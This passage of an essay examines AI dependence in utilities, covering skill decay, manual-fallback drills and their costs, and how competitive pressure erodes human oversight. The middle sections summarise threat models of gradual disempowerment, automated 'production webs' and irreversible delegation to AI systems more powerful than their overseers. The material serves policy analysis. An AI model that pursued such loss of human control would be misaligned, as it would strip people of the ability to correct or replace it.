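On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising at night between Rio de Janeiro and Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. A warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

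The autopilot was conventional automation, and it disconnected as its designers intended. The pilots were qualified, awake and free to act. The French investigators found in their 2012 final report that the two co-pilots flying the aircraft had never trained at high altitude in either manual handling or the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had flown by hand many times, but mostly around take-off and landing, where the aircraft responds differently.

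Automation tends to disengage in difficult conditions, so practising manual control only in easy ones is poor preparation. An operator is most likely to switch off a grid AI during a storm or a cascade of faults, because its training data covers those conditions worst. Someone who has run the network by hand only on mild Sunday mornings would be about as poorly prepared as the co-pilots.

### How unused skills fade

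Unused skills decay at different rates. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled earlier experiments and found that after more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Many of the experiments used people who had only recently learned the task, so experienced operators would probably lose less.

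Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, turning off the automation in stages, and found a similar pattern. The pilots could still handle the aircraft and scan the instruments reasonably well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. This suggests that waterworks staff will remember how to turn a valve long after they forget the order in which to turn the valves. A drill that tests only whether staff can work the equipment would miss most of the loss.

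The best-known evidence on AI comes from medicine. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancer, and their detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* (Reiss) describes a study at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. This let the researchers compare examinations without AI before and after the doctors had become used to it.

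HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports from the paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that the adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the researchers still found that exposure to AI was associated with 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma.

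The random assignment did not cover the comparison that matters here, between an earlier period and a later one. Anything else that changed in late 2021 could explain part of the drop. The doctors may have been busier, for example. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible. According to the press release on Scimex, the researchers also stress the limits of an observational study.

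Even if AI was the cause, a few months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less hard because they were used to a machine marking the growths for them. The researchers refer to an effect on "endoscopist behaviour". A habit of attention might return after a week of practice, whereas a lost skill needs retraining, so a utility would need to know which problem its operators had. Repeating the test after a few shifts without the AI would help it find out.

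### How dependence grows

Handing work to a machine doesn't immediately make an organisation dependent on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about whole societies, which can delegate decisions and still keep the means to replace the system or revise the arrangement. A utility loses those means gradually, often through decisions that look sensible at the time.

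Staffing is the most visible route. According to Hammer, remote connections already let two people run a plant that used to need six. If AI allows another cut, the firm can make it without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who retire. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) adds that students avoid occupations they expect to disappear, so the supply of new operators could run out before AI is ready to replace them. RAND's example is COBOL, an old programming language that few people now learn but many US government systems still use. When 24 million workers lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. Some knowledge is harder to recover. RAND describes nuclear scientists who could not reproduce a component from the 1970s and 1980s without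 a large investment, partly because people had learned the work on the job and had not written it down.

Outdated procedures are harder to notice. A utility might replace a pump and update the AI's model of the plant but not the paper instructions for running the plant without the AI. Staff don't notice the omission because they don't read those instructions.

A third way a service can come to depend on AI is by running its equipment closer to capacity. Suppose a power line can carry 1,000 megawatts (MW), and operators working by hand keep 15% in reserve because their forecasts are rough (these figures are also illustrative). They can use 850 MW. An AI with better forecasts needs a reserve of only 5%, so the utility can use 950 MW and connects new customers to fill the extra 100. If someone switches off the AI five years later, the operators, though as skilled as ever, have to cut off 100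 MW of customers or run the line with a smaller reserve than they can manage safely.

The utility could avoid this by selling the extra 100 MW only to customers who agree to be cut off when the AI is unavailable. In New York, National Grid already uses a system called GridCARE to free up connection capacity for large customers, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. This would make the grid harder to run without the software if the capacity exists only while the software manages it, but not if the capacity was there all along.

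Shared suppliers add a risk that no single utility can see. The SC Media commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* cites a report that describes the AI sector as concentrated in a handful of foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. If five neighbouring utilities buy from different vendors whose products all run on one such model, an outage or a bad update could hit all five at once. They would then struggle to help each other. If each needed four extra operators to run by hand, a shared reserve of ten could cover any two of them, but all five would need twenty. The attack on Aliquippa shows how widely one product can be used. The same campaign compromised at least 75 controllers of that make in the United States, including at least 34 at water and wastewater systems.

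In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace labour gradually and leave people fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. They want utilities and governments to act before fixing problems becomes prohibitively expensive. They cite the 1990s as a precedent, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with. The comparison is persuasive about cost, because removing a connection is much harder once other systems rely on it. It is less useful for predicting how quickly utilities will come to depend on AI, and regulators have had little data on how dependent they already are.

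On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose the policies that govern it. They must then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The first stage is an inventory, although Utility Dive's headline calls the order an audit and mentions the regulators' concern about "growing dependency". The uses that Utility Dive describes are mostly routine, such as inspecting equipment, predicting outages and finding overgrown vegetation in drone images. A utility that lost these tools would work more slowly but would still supply electricity.

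Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked for a similar review in October. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that their petition covers how much human oversight each system has and the use of outside vendors. A regulator with vendor lists from every utility could spot a supplier that utilities didn't know they shared. The inventories would reveal more about dependence if each entry also stated how long the service could run without that system and when staff last tried doing so.

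### What it costs to keep people ready

One control-room desk needs 168 hours of work a week. At 36 hours each, that takes about 4.7 people before training time. Now allow each person six weeks a year for holidays and illness, and a tenth of the remaining time for training:

168 ÷ (36 × 46/52 × 0.9) ≈ 5.9 people

If each costs the utility $150,000 a year, the desk costs about $880,000. A utility with 200,000 customers would pay $4.40 per customer per year, while one with 10,000 would pay $88. All of these figures are illustrative, but smaller utilities do face a higher cost per customer, because a desk needs the same number of people however many customers it serves.

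RAND proposes a cheaper option, a reserve of workers who are periodically recertified and take part in drills. A utility could form such a reserve from its own staff. If twelve employees with other jobs each practised at the desk for five days a year, the 60 working days would cost about $40,000 at the same salary. These employees would have to be called in before they could take over, so the arrangement suits a task that can wait for hours. Five days a year may also be too little practice to maintain the mental skills that fade fastest.

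RAND compares such a reserve to backup generators. It concedes that the reserve looks unproductive until someone needs it, and argues that markets tend to provide too little of it.

### Does the fallback have to be human?

Modern societies depend on many machines that nobody could replace by hand, so AI may not need a manual fallback either. Fly-by-wire airliners use computers to move their control surfaces, and manufacturers protect against failure mainly by installing several computers, some of different designs. A utility could similarly back up one AI with another.

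When a task is too fast for a person to take over, the fallback has to be a machine, and a conventional controller that engineers can verify is a good choice. A second AI is harder to rely on, because it has to keep working when the first one fails. Two AIs from different vendors might still share a foundation model, a cloud provider or a faulty sensor. Until a utility can show that they don't, it can't know whether the second AI would work as a backup.

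Manual operation also has risks of its own. If people make more mistakes than the AI does, each drill exposes customers to some danger. Suppose the AI makes one serious error in 10,000 hours and people make one in 1,000. Two 24-hour drills a year would add:

48 × (1/1,000 − 1/10,000) ≈ 0.043 serious errors a year

That is one extra error in about 23 years, compared with almost one a year from the AI. For most utilities, this would be a reasonable risk to take to know that the fallback works. It would be less reasonable where a single manual error could black out a region, and staff there should practise the dangerous steps in a simulator.

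AI may eventually run networks too complex for any group of people to run as well. The fallback would then have to deliver less. A water company might plan to supply hospitals and keep low pressure in the mains, and a grid operator might plan to carry only 850 of the 950 MW. Unless they set that minimum in advance, "running without the AI" is too vague to test.

### What a drill should measure

Mail & Guardian suggests that a control room that relies heavily on AI should occasionally work without part of it, to find out which decisions slow down and which operations have to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a 100-day project to help small and rural operators, raises the idea of a "Day Without Internet" drill, which would remove any AI that runs in a vendor's cloud, along with the vendor's remote support. Hammer notes that federal rules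 already require US gas pipeline operators to rehearse manual operation.

A service can pass an easy drill without showing that it can run with the AI switched off. The table lists what observers should record and how they could misread each result.

| What to record | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|
| Time until someone notices that the AI has failed | Staff who know the date of the drill are already watching for it |
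| Time until people or conventional controllers are running the plant | The best crew on a weekday morning is faster than the usual crew at night |
| How much of the agreed minimum service continues, and for how long | A two-hour drill ends before a second shift has to take over |
| Wrong or unsafe actions | Calm conditions give staff few chances to make them |
| Other systems that stop working | A program may run for days on old data from the AI before it fails |

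The times are of little use until the utility compares them with how long the service lasts unaided. In the earlier example, the town's tank held 4,000 cubic metres and emptied in eight hours. If staff in a drill take 20 minutes to notice the failure, 90 to call in reserve operators and 40 to get the pumps running by hand, they restore pumping in two and a half hours, well before the tank is empty. But if the AI fails during a heatwave, when the tank is half full and the town draws 800 cubic metres an hour, the water also lasts two and a half hours, so the same response leaves no margin.

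Counting passes and failures is a weak way to measure a fallback. If a utility holds four drills a year and passes all twelve over three years, the results are still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a fallback that fails about 22% of the time. The utility learns more by recording the margin in each drill, because it can then see the time to take over rise from two hours to three while every drill still counts as a pass.

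Live drills should start at times of low demand, with the AI running but disconnected from the equipment, so that staff can reconnect it if they get into trouble. Staff should practise for storms and heatwaves in a simulator. If they fail a drill, more training may not fix the problem quickly enough. Until they pass, the utility should return some of the AI's tasks to staff or stop promising customers capacity that only the AI can deliver.

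## Why might competition erode human control?

Most of what keeps people in control of an AI costs money. A utility's budget shows the cost of a fully staffed desk, live drills and spare capacity, but not the accidents they prevent. A firm that skips these measures can charge less or earn more as long as nothing goes wrong. Several writers argue that this competitive pressure will erode human control even if nobody decides to give it up.

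### Drift inside a firm

The oldest version of this argument predates modern AI. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes an organisation as operating within three limits: bankruptcy, a workload that staff won't accept, and unsafe operation. People keep trying small changes in how they work. Managers favour changes that cut costs, and staff favour those that save effort, so the changes that last tend to move the organisation away from bankruptcy and overwork and towards the limit of safe operation.

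Several layers of protection make this drift harder to notice. If someone weakens one layer, nothing visible happens because the others still work. One person's shortcut may be safe only while nobody else takes a different one, and no one sees all the shortcuts. Rasmussen concludes that layered defences are likely to decay over time when cost pressure dominates. His example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and crew working patterns all contributed, and the people who made them were each trying to be efficient in their own department.

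The same thing could happen at a utility that uses AI. An operations manager raises the number of approvals per shift, a planner connects more customers because the AI can manage with a smaller reserve, and a training manager moves the annual drill to a quiet Sunday. Each can defend the change by pointing to protections that the other two have weakened.

Rasmussen also blames the accidents at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl on drift under cost pressure "in an aggressive, competitive environment". But the Chernobyl plant belonged to the Soviet state and had no commercial rivals, so pressure to meet targets with limited time and money seems to be enough to cause drift without competition.

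### Selection among firms

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a scenario in which one firm's refusal to reduce oversight might not help. People check an AI's output carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, firms remove the checks "in the name of efficiency", and any firm that keeps them loses out to its competitors.

Hendrycks bases this argument on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Hendrycks applies them to AI systems, but they could also describe ways of running a utility. Utilities differ in how much they delegate to AI, they copy each other, and the cheapest approach may spread.

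Selection through market share alone would be slow, however. Suppose that firms without oversight serve a tenth of all customers and grow 3% a year faster than the rest (an illustrative figure). To reach half the market, the ratio of their customers to everyone else's has to rise ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1:

years to reach half the market = ln(9) ÷ ln(1.03) ≈ 74

Even if they grew 10% faster, it would take 23 years. Imitation can be much faster, because a board can copy a rival's staffing in a single budget. The argument therefore depends mostly on what firms copy, and it can apply to utilities that never compete for the same customers.

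Hendrycks concedes that firms have some economic reasons to make AI safer, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. He cites AI developers' move from readable rules to learned models that performed better. This is weak evidence about utilities, whose relays still use readable rules.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how a whole economy might lose control without any single firm causing it. Christiano argues that machine learning is best at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, and that institutions already favour such goals. In a utility, cost per customer and minutes of outage are easy to measure, but the remaining safety margin is not. An AI could improve both numbers for years by using up the margin. Christiano expects people to correct bad measures for a while, until the systems become too complex for human reasoning to keep up. He adds that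 a society good at fixing small failures may get no medium-sized warning before many automated systems fail together. He presents this as what happens if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what people intend.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines a "production web" of automated companies, including utilities, that trade mainly with one another. Companies that automate slowly fall behind. Regulators lose track of what the faster companies are doing, and by the time people want to stop them, everyone depends on them for basic needs. Critch retells the story with different jobs automated first, and it ends the same way because competitive pressure drives every version. If one company holds back, another takes its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make individual AI systems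 safer. He acknowledges that some industries have competed to raise standards, so the story need not fit every sector.

### If firms no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. The need for human work is easy to overlook because it has always been there. A utility that needs sixty operators has to listen when they say a limit is unsafe, since they could refuse or resign. If an AI does their work, they lose that influence even if no rule changes.

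Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons why firms would hand over work to AI. Rivals that delegate more may decide faster and better. A firm can copy an AI cheaply, whereas a person needs years of training. Employing people brings taxes and legal duties that using AI mostly doesn't. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. Kulveit and colleagues expect strict oversight to put companies at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive, but they don't measure it.

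*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a formal model that supports part of this argument. In the model, AIs that compete for human cooperation offer people more in return. But once the AIs no longer depend on people, that cooperation is worthless to them, however many AIs there are. The model assumes that AIs bargain for themselves, which is far from how any utility uses them now.

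*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Infrastructure is a plausible place for an interruption, because AI adoption might halt for years if investigators traced a blackout to an AI.

The argument is worth examining first as it applies to a single utility, because a town could lose practical control of its water supply long before anything happened to civilisation.

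### A model with two firms

Suppose two telecoms firms each use an AI to run their network (all figures are illustrative). Human oversight costs each firm $2 million a year. Without it, a firm has an extra 1% chance each year of an accident that does $500 million of damage, an expected loss of $5 million a year. The firm bears $2.5 million of that, and the other $2.5 million is an external cost, which falls on people outside the firm.

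A firm without rivals keeps oversight, because keeping it costs 2 and dropping it costs 2.5. If the firm has a rival and only one of them drops oversight, that one can cut its prices and take business worth 1 from the other. The table shows what one firm pays in each case.

| | Rival keeps oversight | Rival drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps oversight | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Firm drops oversight | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 2.5 |

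Dropping oversight saves each firm 0.5, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop it and lose 2.5 each, when they would have lost only 2 each if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The public does worse than the firms. Total losses, including the public's, rise from 4, the cost of oversight at both firms, to 10, the expected accident damage without it.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) finds the same problem among individual users of AI. Each saves time by not checking the output, but together they lower the standard of knowledge they all rely on.

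People don't always follow such incentives. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which companies race to develop AI. A safe move advances a company by 1.0 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The unsafe move earns more in every round, but it creates a risk that the company will lose all its earnings at the end. AI models used more extreme strategies than people did, and people's strategies varied more. Real managers may vary too, although a manager who keeps oversight under competitive pressure still has to explain the lost business.

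### What would change the outcome?

In the model, a firm drops oversight when:

cost of oversight + business gained > share of the loss it bears × extra expected loss

With the figures above, the left side is 2 + 1 = 3 and the right side is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Any change that reverses this inequality would keep oversight in place.

If the firm had to pay for all the damage, the right side would become 5, and keeping oversight would be the better choice whatever the rival does. Paying for just over 60% would be enough. But a firm can't pay more than it has. If it is worth 250 and the accident does 500 of damage, it goes bankrupt and still pays for only half, whatever the law requires. Compulsory insurance could cover the rest, and would restore the incentive to keep oversight if the insurer charged more to firms without it.

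If a regulator lets the firm recover the cost of oversight from customers, oversight costs the firm little or nothing. In the model, recovering just over 0.5 of the oversight cost of 2 is enough to make oversight worthwhile for the firm. Cost recovery works best where customers can't switch to a cheaper rival. It can backfire if the regulator lets the firm recover accident losses instead. A monopoly that could pass on more than 0.5 of its 2.5 share of accident losses, but none of its oversight costs, would be better off dropping oversight.

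A binding common rule makes both firms keep oversight. Each then pays $2 million instead of $2.5 million, so the firms could reasonably ask for the rule. Each would still save $0.5 million by secretly breaking it, so the expected penalty must be larger than that. If inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, the fine must exceed $5 million. The rule must also cover every serious rival, or firms outside it will take the business.

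Firms might keep human oversight without a rule requiring it if they can watch each other. A firm that drops oversight gains 0.5 a year until its rival notices and does the same, after which both lose 0.5 a year compared with keeping it. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, a strategy of copying the other player's last move did well when the same players met repeatedly. But a rival can't easily see whether the operators at a staffed desk are checking anything.

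The outcome also depends on how much harm follows from dropping oversight. The next table varies only the extra expected loss.

| Extra expected loss without oversight | Best for everyone together | Firm without rivals | Firm with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Drop | Drops | Drops |
| 2 to 4 | Keep | Drops | Drops |
| 4 to 6 | Keep | Keeps | Drops |
| Above 6 | Keep | Keeps | Keeps |

Competition changes the decision only when the loss is between 4 and 6. When the loss is between 2 and 4, a monopoly also drops oversight that the public needs, because it ignores the external cost.

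Managers also act on their estimate of the loss, which may be wrong. If the chance of an accident is 1% each year, there is a 90% chance of a decade without one. If a decade without an accident leads managers to lower their estimate from 5 to 3, even a monopoly will drop oversight, though the true loss is still 5. Rasmussen's drift can happen this way even when managers calculate carefully.

"Competition" often refers to four pressures: rivalry between firms, cost-cutting, rivalry between states, and attackers who work at machine speed. These pressures call for different remedies, and the model includes only the first, as business lost to a rival.

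### Rivalry between firms

Many infrastructure networks are regulated monopolies, which is the best reply to the worry that competition will erode human control. A household can't buy water from a different set of pipes, so a water company that keeps its human operators loses no customers to one that replaces them. That largely answers the worry for water supply and local power lines, but the reply is weaker for telecoms, cloud services and power stations, which do compete in many places. Monopolies also buy AI from competing vendors, which have reason to promise that their products need few staff.

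Investors can apply pressure even where customers can't leave. In the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Robert M. Lee, head of the security firm Dragos, writes that boards, executives and investors are pushing AI into the control of physical equipment. He says this leaves less time for testing and reduces scrutiny of new vendors. Lee gives no figures for this pressure, and his firm sells security monitoring for such equipment, but his account describes Rasmussen's mechanism in firms that use AI.

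Oversight can also be a selling point. A hospital might pay extra for a network whose owner has shown that it can run without AI. In the model, if oversight gained a firm 1 in business instead of losing it 1, the firm would keep oversight whatever its rival did. But any firm can advertise human oversight, so the hospital needs evidence, such as the results of a drill that outsiders observed.

Customers' choices also can't protect people who aren't customers. Woods (2025), in slides on AI agents and system failures, describes how a breakdown at one company can cut off critical services to many others that seem unrelated. His benchmark is the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025, which was followed within about a month by outages at Azure and Cloudflare. A patient whose clinic closes because its supplier's supplier failed could not have chosen a more careful provider.

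### Cost-cutting without rivals

Even without rivals, a monopoly can have reason to cut operators' jobs, because it lacks money or wants higher profits. If a regulator fixes its prices for five years and the firm keeps whatever it saves, cutting an operator's job raises its profit. A city-owned waterworks has the same incentive to cut jobs when the council reduces its budget.

However, outages are costly and visible, so managers have strong personal reasons to avoid them. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, quotes a security specialist who says that even small disruptions to infrastructure have highly visible consequences. In recent attacks on US water systems, pressure changes in some towns were enough for officials to advise boiling water as a precaution. A manager responsible for several such incidents would probably soon lose their job.

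The savings from dropping oversight come immediately, but the outage may come much later. In the model, a manager who drops oversight and leaves after five years has a 95% chance of leaving before the outage. The weakening that leads to an outage usually isn't visible.

Rasmussen's proposed remedies address that problem. He warns that people tend to use up any extra safety margin by adapting to it, and that safety campaigns work only while someone keeps them going. He is more hopeful about making the limits of safe operation visible to workers and letting them practise near those limits. For a utility, that could mean reporting the margin in each drill and the share of planted errors that operators catch on the same page as the savings.

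Removing the approval step can also make the service safer as well as cheaper, if operators cause more accidents by overruling a good AI than they prevent by catching its errors. The top row of the table covers this case, where the extra loss is below 2 or even negative.

But a firm will often reach that conclusion too early. A monopoly in the model drops oversight once the expected loss falls below 4, although the public benefits from keeping it until the loss falls below 2. Someone who doesn't profit from the decision should therefore check the evidence that the AI is safer. The firm should also keep the people who set the limits and maintain the fallback, because a good record in normal operation is little evidence of what happens when the AI is unavailable.

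### Rivalry between states

Governments may be reluctant to demand oversight if they fear falling behind other countries. Christiano expects that a state that slows down will quickly lose ground economically and militarily. In one version of Critch's story, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or decline. A common rule is hard to enforce because no regulator has authority over all the competing countries.

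This argument fits infrastructure poorly in one respect. A water utility in Ohio has no foreign competitors, and staffing a control room adds little to the price of power. In the illustrative example of a utility with 200,000 customers, a desk staffed around the clock cost $4.40 per customer a year, which is too little to make a factory move abroad. Limits on how hard an AI may run the network could matter more. If looser limits let existing lines carry more power, a government competing to attract data centres might badly want the extra capacity.

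Rivalry between states also gives governments a reason to keep manual fallback. Lee reports that in December 2025 a group known as ELECTRUM, which he also blames for the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, attacked systems that manage renewable energy in Poland. A government that expects such attacks should want a grid that people can run without its usual software. The same government may still push hard for faster AI in its weapons or research laboratories.

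### Attackers at machine speed

Attackers create a different kind of pressure, because a defender who waits for human approval may lose to attacking software that doesn't. In POWER, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes that AI can now find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an incident and recover from it. Sabin reports that US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that is common in infrastructure and was central to the attacks on water systems. Experts told Sabin that AI has reduced the time and skill hackers need to break in, but hasn't fundamentally changed how they do it.

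A binding rule for utilities doesn't help here, because attackers won't follow it, and full liability doesn't slow the attack down. If a defence has to work within seconds or minutes, some of it must be automatic. A utility that refuses all automation to preserve human control could lose both safety and control.

But much of the delay has little to do with waiting for approval. Lee says that industrial organisations with good visibility into their operational networks detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Better-run firms may buy more monitoring, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. But when an intruder goes unnoticed for weeks, saving five minutes on an operator's approval makes almost no difference. Most of Simonovich's own advice also leaves operators in charge. He recommends faster software fixes, networks divided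 into separate parts, accounts with minimal access, and backups of known safe settings. Taking a controller off the internet protects it regardless of how fast an attacker moves.

Where speed matters, a utility can authorise a narrow response in advance. It might let software disconnect an infected office computer, or cut the remote link to a pump while leaving the pump's local controller running. The utility need not let the software open breakers across a region. Thapa and colleagues call this kind of restriction "bounded deployment", which in their definition also includes a way to reverse the AI's actions.

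Even a narrow automatic response needs testing against attackers. If unusual traffic makes the software disconnect a control room, an attacker only has to imitate that traffic to cut off the operators' view of the plant. Defensive AI also needs wide access to monitor the system, which makes it a valuable target. The need for speed is therefore a good argument for automatically isolating a few computers, but not for letting the same AI run the plant.

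### Which premises does the objection need?

For a single utility, the objection holds only if four conditions are met. Oversight must cost money that the firm could otherwise keep. Dropping it must make serious harm more likely. The firm must bear too little of that harm, or underestimate it. Finally, regulators, insurers and customers must be unable to stop the firm in time. Competition makes oversight more expensive to keep, but the desire to cut costs can be enough to make a firm without rivals drop it too.

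The least doubtful of these premises is that oversight is costly. How much harm it prevents varies by task, and a well-tested AI may do better alone on some tasks. Large outages nearly always hurt people outside the firm, although liability and insurance can shift part of that cost back to the firm. The most uncertain premise is whether institutions can restrain firms, which they could do in water supply but perhaps not in cloud services.

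The larger claim about civilisation depends on three further conditions. First, AI has to become better value than people at almost all work, not just at running pumps. Second, rules have to give way to the same pressures as firms. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen when automated companies use their wealth to influence governments. Third, people must be unable to take the work back later. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano argued that delegation on a very large scale eventually becomes impossible to reverse, because the system doing the work is more powerful than the people who delegated it and almost everyone involved opposes going back.

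None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. Sienicki and Sienicki treat competitive deployment as its own route to disaster, but they note that human control can still be adequate when AI's capabilities grow faster than people's means of control, because it may have started with a wide margin. They also want separate evidence for each step from a local failure to a permanent one.

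For a single utility, returning to human control can become difficult much sooner, even if no powerful AI resists, once the utility has lost its experienced operators or its spare capacity.

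## What has competition done to human oversight so far?

Firms were under pressure to replace or hurry their human overseers long before modern AI. In some industries, competition led firms to take decisions away from people within a few years, while in others, firms that had to compete did not become less safe. Most of the best-documented cases involve conventional automation, and none comes from a waterworks or a grid control room, so each applies only partly to AI in critical infrastructure.

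### Trading at machine speed

Exchanges moved from human dealers to computers mainly because faster traders make more money. A trader who reacts first to a price change gets the better price, so a firm that waits for a person to approve each order loses money to one that doesn't. By 2010, people at the fastest US trading firms wrote trading programs and set their limits, and the programs placed the orders.

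On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when markets were already falling, a fund manager set a program to sell a large number of E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of US shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. That rule makes sense if heavy trading means many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about nine minutes. Then they began selling too, and for a minute and a half they mostly traded contracts with one another.

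The program treated repeated trading of the same contracts as a busy market. As an illustration, if other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If they passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though nobody new wanted to buy. The index fell about 3% in four minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

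At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2010), also dated the start of the recovery to this pause. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51 p.m., even as the price rose.

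Nobody can diagnose a market in five seconds, so the pause probably helped by stopping the computers from trading with one another while other orders arrived. Prices might have recovered anyway, but the timing and the mechanism are both consistent with the pause having helped. People had exercised this control in advance, as they do when they set a protective relay.

The pause covered one contract on one exchange. Many individual shares had a separate crisis that afternoon, and exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous. Share exchanges had different rules for slowing trading, so a trader who met a delay at one could send the order to another. An exchange that paused alone would therefore lose business and might not calm the market. Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chairman, told a Senate committee within weeks that the regulator was working with the exchanges to limit how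 far a share's price could move before trading paused. In June the SEC approved a common rule, described in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every US market had to stop trading it for another five, so no exchange could win business by staying open.

The common rule that protected the market from wild prices did not protect a firm from its own software. Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, had left an unused function in its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges. According to the SEC's 2013 account, programmers had broken that function in 2005 when they moved a section of code. In late July 2012 staff installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some orders triggered the broken function. The router no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

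In 45 minutes, Knight's router sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Its staff were at work throughout. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes them trying to find the fault while the router kept sending orders, because the firm's risk monitor could not stop the orders automatically. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them.

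Knight already had a legal duty to prevent this. The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the rule requires firms to have controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. The SEC found that Knight, in its reviews, had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, a small fraction of the loss.

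Knight's case counts against the view that making firms pay for accidents will keep them careful. The firm had too few safeguards even though it had to bear the ruinous loss itself, probably because its managers never imagined the accident. The prospect of paying for an accident can't influence managers who don't think it could happen.

The experience of financial markets mainly supports setting limits in advance and applying them to every competitor. The markets' remedies would work less well for infrastructure, because an exchange can close for five minutes and cancel bad trades afterwards, but a grid operator can't suspend the electricity supply or undo the damage to a burnt-out transformer.

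### Nuclear plants under new owners

From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition. Almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent producers, who sold power at wholesale market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to cut costs, while others expected them to manage the reactors better.

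The new owners did get more electricity out of the reactors. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) used 40 years of reactor-level records and associated the change with a 10% increase in operating performance. An earlier version (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) valued the increase at about $2.5 billion a year. Most of the gain came from shorter outages. On its own, this result is consistent with the critics' fears, because an owner can shorten an outage by working more efficiently or by skipping maintenance.

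Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, looked at safety directly with a method called difference in differences. A simple comparison of safety before and after the sales would mislead, because the whole industry was changing over the same years. The method subtracts the change at plants that kept their old owners. Suppose reportable incidents at sold plants fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year while those at unsold plants fell from 1.0 to 0.8 (again illustrative):

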